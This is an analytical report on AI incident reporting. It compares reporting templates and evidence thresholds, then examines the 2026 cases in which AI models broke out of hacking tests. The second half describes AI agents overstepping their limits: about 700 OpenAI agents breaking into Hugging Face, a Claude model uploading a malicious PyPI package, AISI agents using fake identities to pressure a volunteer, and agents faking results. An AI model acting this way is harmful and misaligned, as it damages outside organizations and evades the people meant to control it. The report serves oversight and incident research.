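If an authority accepts reports about suspected causes, the form should show which answers are uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for this. Under their proposal, the authority gives the first report an identification number, which the reporter uses to link follow-up and final reports. Each report gets an automatic timestamp, so a reader can see what the reporter knew and when.

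The reporter marks some answers as *known*, *estimated* or *unknown*. In the emergency department case, the date of death would be known. The date the tool began to fail would be unknown on March 3, might be estimated on March 20 and would be known on May 15. The template also has one field for what the system did, without causal claims, and another for suspected causes.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" A provider can't answer this properly if it doesn't yet know whether anything went wrong. The form also has an undefined "end date", which could mean the day the provider fixed the tool or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal.

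Their own template applies its three labels to dates, numbers of people and economic damage, but not to whether the AI contributed to the harm. For that, a reporter can only list "suspected" factors or tick "unknown", so a provider that is 10% sure its tool was at fault could give the same answer as one that is 90% sure. A field for the AI's role, with options such as suspected, probable, confirmed and ruled out, would fix this.

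The OECD's framework is meant to let different countries collect comparable reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 add details such as the AI's level of autonomy. Only seven are mandatory:

- a title
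- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The framework sets a low evidence threshold because it requires supporting material but doesn't specify how strong that material must be. It also makes the date and the AI system's name optional, so a complete report could still be impossible to match with another report about the same event.

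The framework's options for the AI's relation to the incident include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but not "suspected" or "unknown". The form allows several answers, so the hospital could tick both "contributing factor" and "human error". Readers couldn't tell whether the hospital meant that both had contributed or that it didn't know which one had. The submitter could explain this in the free text, but anyone counting ticked boxes would miss the explanation. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to adapt the form, so a country could add the missing options.

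### Seven choices and a missing eighth

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices. The table applies them to Article 73.

| Design choice | Options | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, governments and others | Providers report to national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety and rights |
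| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The authority knows the provider |
| What happens afterward | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action and a notice to the Commission |

None of the seven choices sets how much evidence a report needs. Two systems could match on all seven and still produce very different totals if one accepts suspicions and the other requires a finding.

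Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability. Staged reports wouldn't remove that need. Even if an authority waited until after the final report to consider a penalty, the provider would know from the start that a penalty was possible.

A numbering system should also link reports of the same incident from different people. Wei and Heim note that in the American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. If the hospital and the provider each filed under a separate number, an AI register could count one death twice and fail to show that one account corroborated the other.

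### Burden, missing updates and mixed totals

Staged reports require more work than a single form. Sidhu and colleagues respond that the first report should contain only what a reporter can reasonably provide, and that technical details and a full analysis of the cause should come later. Perset and colleagues similarly say they kept their list of mandatory criteria short to streamline reporting.

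The template by Sidhu and colleagues is still demanding, with 17 required fields, one of which is filled in automatically. The required fields include the model's version, which a patient's family could not find out. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report. A register could require the version from providers and let everyone else answer "unknown".

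Another problem is that some reporters will never update their first report. The identification numbers and timestamps would make unfinished cases easy to find, but Sidhu and colleagues propose no deadline for follow-ups.

The missing updates are also unlikely to be random. A provider that finds its system was not to blame has good reason to report this, but one that finds it was may prefer to leave the case open. The table uses invented figures to show the possible effect on 100 first reports. In this example, providers file a final report in 90% of the cases where the AI was not to blame, but in only half of those where it was.

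| | AI contributed | AI did not contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cases with a final report | 20 | 54 | 74 |
| Cases still open | 20 | 6 | 26 |

AI contributed to 40% of all cases, but to only 27% of those with final reports (20/74) and 77% of those still open (20/26). Closing old open cases as unproven would therefore remove half of the real incidents.

Published totals could be too high or too low. For example, if 40 incidents had occurred, a register that counted every first report might show 100, while one that counted only confirmed cases might show 20. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, so a count of these notices would mix suspected and confirmed cases.

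Sidhu and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing machine-readable reports, so that researchers can add their own categories and compare cases. This works only if researchers have access to the reports. If the Commission publishes only totals, it should give the confirmed, ruled-out and open cases separately. In the example, readers would then know that AI had contributed to between 20 and 46 incidents, provided the final reports were correct.

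## The 2026 test breakouts at AI companies

Companies can report only the failures they notice. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't realize this until a week after the attack ended. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests, and British government testers had reported a related case.

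All of these tests measured how well a model could hack. Testers usually give the model a made-up target and switch off the safeguards that normally block attacks, so a mistake in the setup can turn the exercise into a real attack.

### The victim published first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, brought in outside specialists and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

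OpenAI later gave its side in a technical report. The table combines the two accounts with later findings.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misusing an internal server during a hacking test. The staff let the test continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server, and takes it offline. |
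| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its notice. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation. |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack. |
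| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports. |
| September 25 | Researchers at Parse publish their own reconstruction. |

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents stored their files. None of these details were in Hugging Face's public notice, so OpenAI couldn't have copied them. Because the two companies had investigated separately until then, their matching findings are much stronger corroboration than several news stories based on one announcement.

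OpenAI also had something to gain from its admission. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a journalist's objection that OpenAI could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. Outsiders had to weigh a similar motive in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report without hearing from a victim, but in this case they can rely on Hugging Face for the basic facts.

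### What two parties support

The rest of OpenAI's account has more uneven support.

| Claim | Support outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs |
| The agent was OpenAI's | The matching evidence of July 20 |
| OpenAI's internal server had unknown software flaws | JFrog, which makes the software |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Outside investigators, working from OpenAI's records |
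| OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved | None |
| The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customers | None |

JFrog's release notes list eight CVE entries, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but a hired adviser provides weaker support than a victim or a supplier with its own evidence.

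The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. They could test OpenAI's interpretation of its records, but they had less opportunity to check whether the records were complete. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a narrower period that began on July 7. Both periods exclude May, when agents first used the server to leave messages for one another.

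The investigation still raised the count of attacking agents from one or two to roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An editor in July could therefore have been right that the attack happened and that OpenAI's models were behind it, but understated its scale by a factor of several hundred.

OpenAI's discovery on July 5 was a near miss that other companies could have learned from. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog the next day, as coordinated disclosure requires, but there was no equivalent place to report that AI agents had taken over a server. The attack on Hugging Face began five days later. A warning might not have prevented it, because OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet understand how the agents were cooperating. But the case resembles one from 1974, when United's warning about an approach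 to Washington reached its own pilots but not TWA's.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

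The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed these cases, they would probably never have entered a register. Anthropic didn't name the organizations, so outsiders can't ask them for their logs.

In the one incident that left public evidence, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software, and 15 outside systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic has published the transcript of that run. For evidence on the other incidents, outsiders have to wait for METR, which has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate independently.

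On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that happened in January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Preparing for the outside review thus made the count more complete before METR had published any findings.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which leaves open how many milder ones there were. Finding all four known cases is also weak evidence that the search catches most such incidents. A method that detected only 47% of them would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴), and cases that are already known may be easier than average to find.

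Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as intended), because Claude had apparently believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now describes the models' behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness.

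The new judgment rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the original incident but continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. A register that had recorded only "misconfiguration" as the cause in July would have needed a correction 41 days later, although the facts of the three break-ins hadn't changed.

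### The British testers' case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The investigation found that agents had targeted real people and organizations without permission, and that one had used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

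GitHub, where the agent posted the code, partly corroborated the incident by confirming that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The volunteer could also confirm the exchange. But AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, so later researchers will have less to examine.

The AI Incident Database could treat the refused code as near harm, since a person outside the AI system stopped it. It is harder to decide how many incidents to record. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 test runs, all in one evaluation, and considers most of them part of a single line of activity. A register could justify recording 1, 10 or 19 incidents from the same facts.

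AISI also reported how many runs it conducted, which most accounts of AI incidents omit. Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Anthropic's July review found 6 runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts in one difficult test with open internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a much larger collection of tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) treats AISI's case as separate from Anthropic's own incidents, so adding it to Anthropic's four wouldn't count anything twice.

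### Meta and Google

The first report about Meta came from unnamed sources. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company.

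At first, an editor had much the same evidence for this story as for the Swedish one about *The Challenge Sverige*. Only the companies' responses showed that one was right and the other apparently wrong.

Outsiders could check almost nothing in Meta's statement, which Huo (2026) called brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. The company that Meta's model had entered remained unnamed.

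In September, Google confirmed that its model Gemini had entered the systems of three organizations in May during a test by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Google told reporters that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, but it published no logs or technical report. Anthropic's reruns are a reason for caution, since a model that stops once may not stop the next time.

### One attack, nine entries

The AI Incident Database has one record for the Hugging Face attack. An early Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026), lists the record's creation date as July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Under the database's rules, an editor could have created the record on July 16, before anyone knew which model was responsible.

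The current version of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* has 12 reports attached and dated notes covering developments up to the September reconstruction. The editor inferred from Hugging Face's mention of a weekend that the attack happened on July 11, and OpenAI's report later supported that date. The title still includes the word "reportedly", although both the victim and the company responsible have confirmed the attack. Under the database's guide, the title could state the attack as fact.

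Anthropic's July disclosure became three records, one for each incident. All three records share at least one report, Wired's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), so adding up their reports would count that article three times.

The AI Incident Database has 4 records for the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents, while the OECD's automated monitor has at least 11. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated July 21, was the first of at least nine entries about the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated July 30, covers all three Anthropic incidents, as does OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

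Some of the extra entries also contain errors:

- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to July 22, six days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.
- OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes break-ins at outside companies but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network.
- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) merges the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cases.

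The monitor's two entries on Meta differ on whether the event caused harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Both classify the event as an incident. A stricter evidence threshold wouldn't have prevented the duplicate entries, because the events were real and well supported.

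### Why California required no report

The Hugging Face attack is among the best-documented AI incidents so far, yet OpenAI had no duty to report it under California's SB 53. No one is known to have been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below the law's billion-dollar threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack didn't qualify.

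KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also attributes this to the law's exception for safety tests, but that exception covers only deception.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong, though he expected to do more as AI developed. By September 9 he was more critical, and Pho reported that Wiener thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier, tougher bill, instead of vetoing it.

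OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this description, since the agents downloaded private code. The word "could" might also extend the requirement to near misses. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure.

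The proposal could also help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order can't change SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so a similar attack could still go unreported in California. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure rules for tests of advanced models.

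### Three levels of evidence

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases and assigns each important claim to one of three levels. Level A is first-hand evidence that readers can trace to a named source, such as a company involved, a technical report or a regulator. Level B is reputable reporting that makes clear who made the claim. Level C covers inference, unverified summaries and anything found only in an AI-generated answer, which can be used to raise questions but not to establish facts.

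Applied to three claims about the breakouts, the levels work like this:

| Claim | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | A | Both companies published first-hand accounts |
| Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases | B | Google told reporters this but published no technical report |
| The agents escaped during trials of a new "Persistent Mode" | C | The claim is in an AI-generated summary, and OpenAI's report gives a different account |

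The last claim comes from the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026). Grading each claim separately is useful because one article can contain claims at all three levels. Raftari also warns of "source laundering", in which an AI-generated answer puts a respected outlet's name beside a statement that the outlet's article doesn't support.

Level A evidence comes from a source close to the event, but that source may not be independent or correct. Anthropic's July explanation of what Claude believed was Level A evidence, and Anthropic withdrew it. OpenAI's statement that its customers were unaffected has the same grade as the break-in, although a second party corroborated only the break-in. Raftari acknowledges that the companies involved wrote much of the public record. A register could keep the three levels and add a separate mark for corroboration.

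### What silence means

In July, KQED listed AI developers that hadn't disclosed any similar events, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese companies. It warned that their silence didn't prove they'd had none. Within about two months, Google and Meta had both confirmed break-ins, and Google's had happened in May, before KQED's list.

A company may be silent because it had no breakout, because it didn't notice one or because it chose not to disclose it. Anthropic was silent about its January incident for months because it hadn't noticed the breakout. Google reportedly kept quiet at first because it judged that the affected companies hadn't suffered damage, which amounts to a severity threshold that nobody outside Google could see or challenge. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to the companies that remain silent.

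Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 50% chance of having had a breakout, a 50% chance of noticing it if it happened, and a 50% chance of telling the public if it noticed. Three-quarters of companies with a breakout would then be silent, and so would all companies without one. A company's silence should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that it had a breakout only from 50% to 43% (0.375/0.875).

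A published search would be more informative. If a company used a search method with a 90% chance of finding a breakout and truthfully reported finding none, the estimate would fall to 9% (0.05/0.55). Outsiders would need to know which records the company had searched, since Anthropic's first review left out some records and missed a case as a result. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
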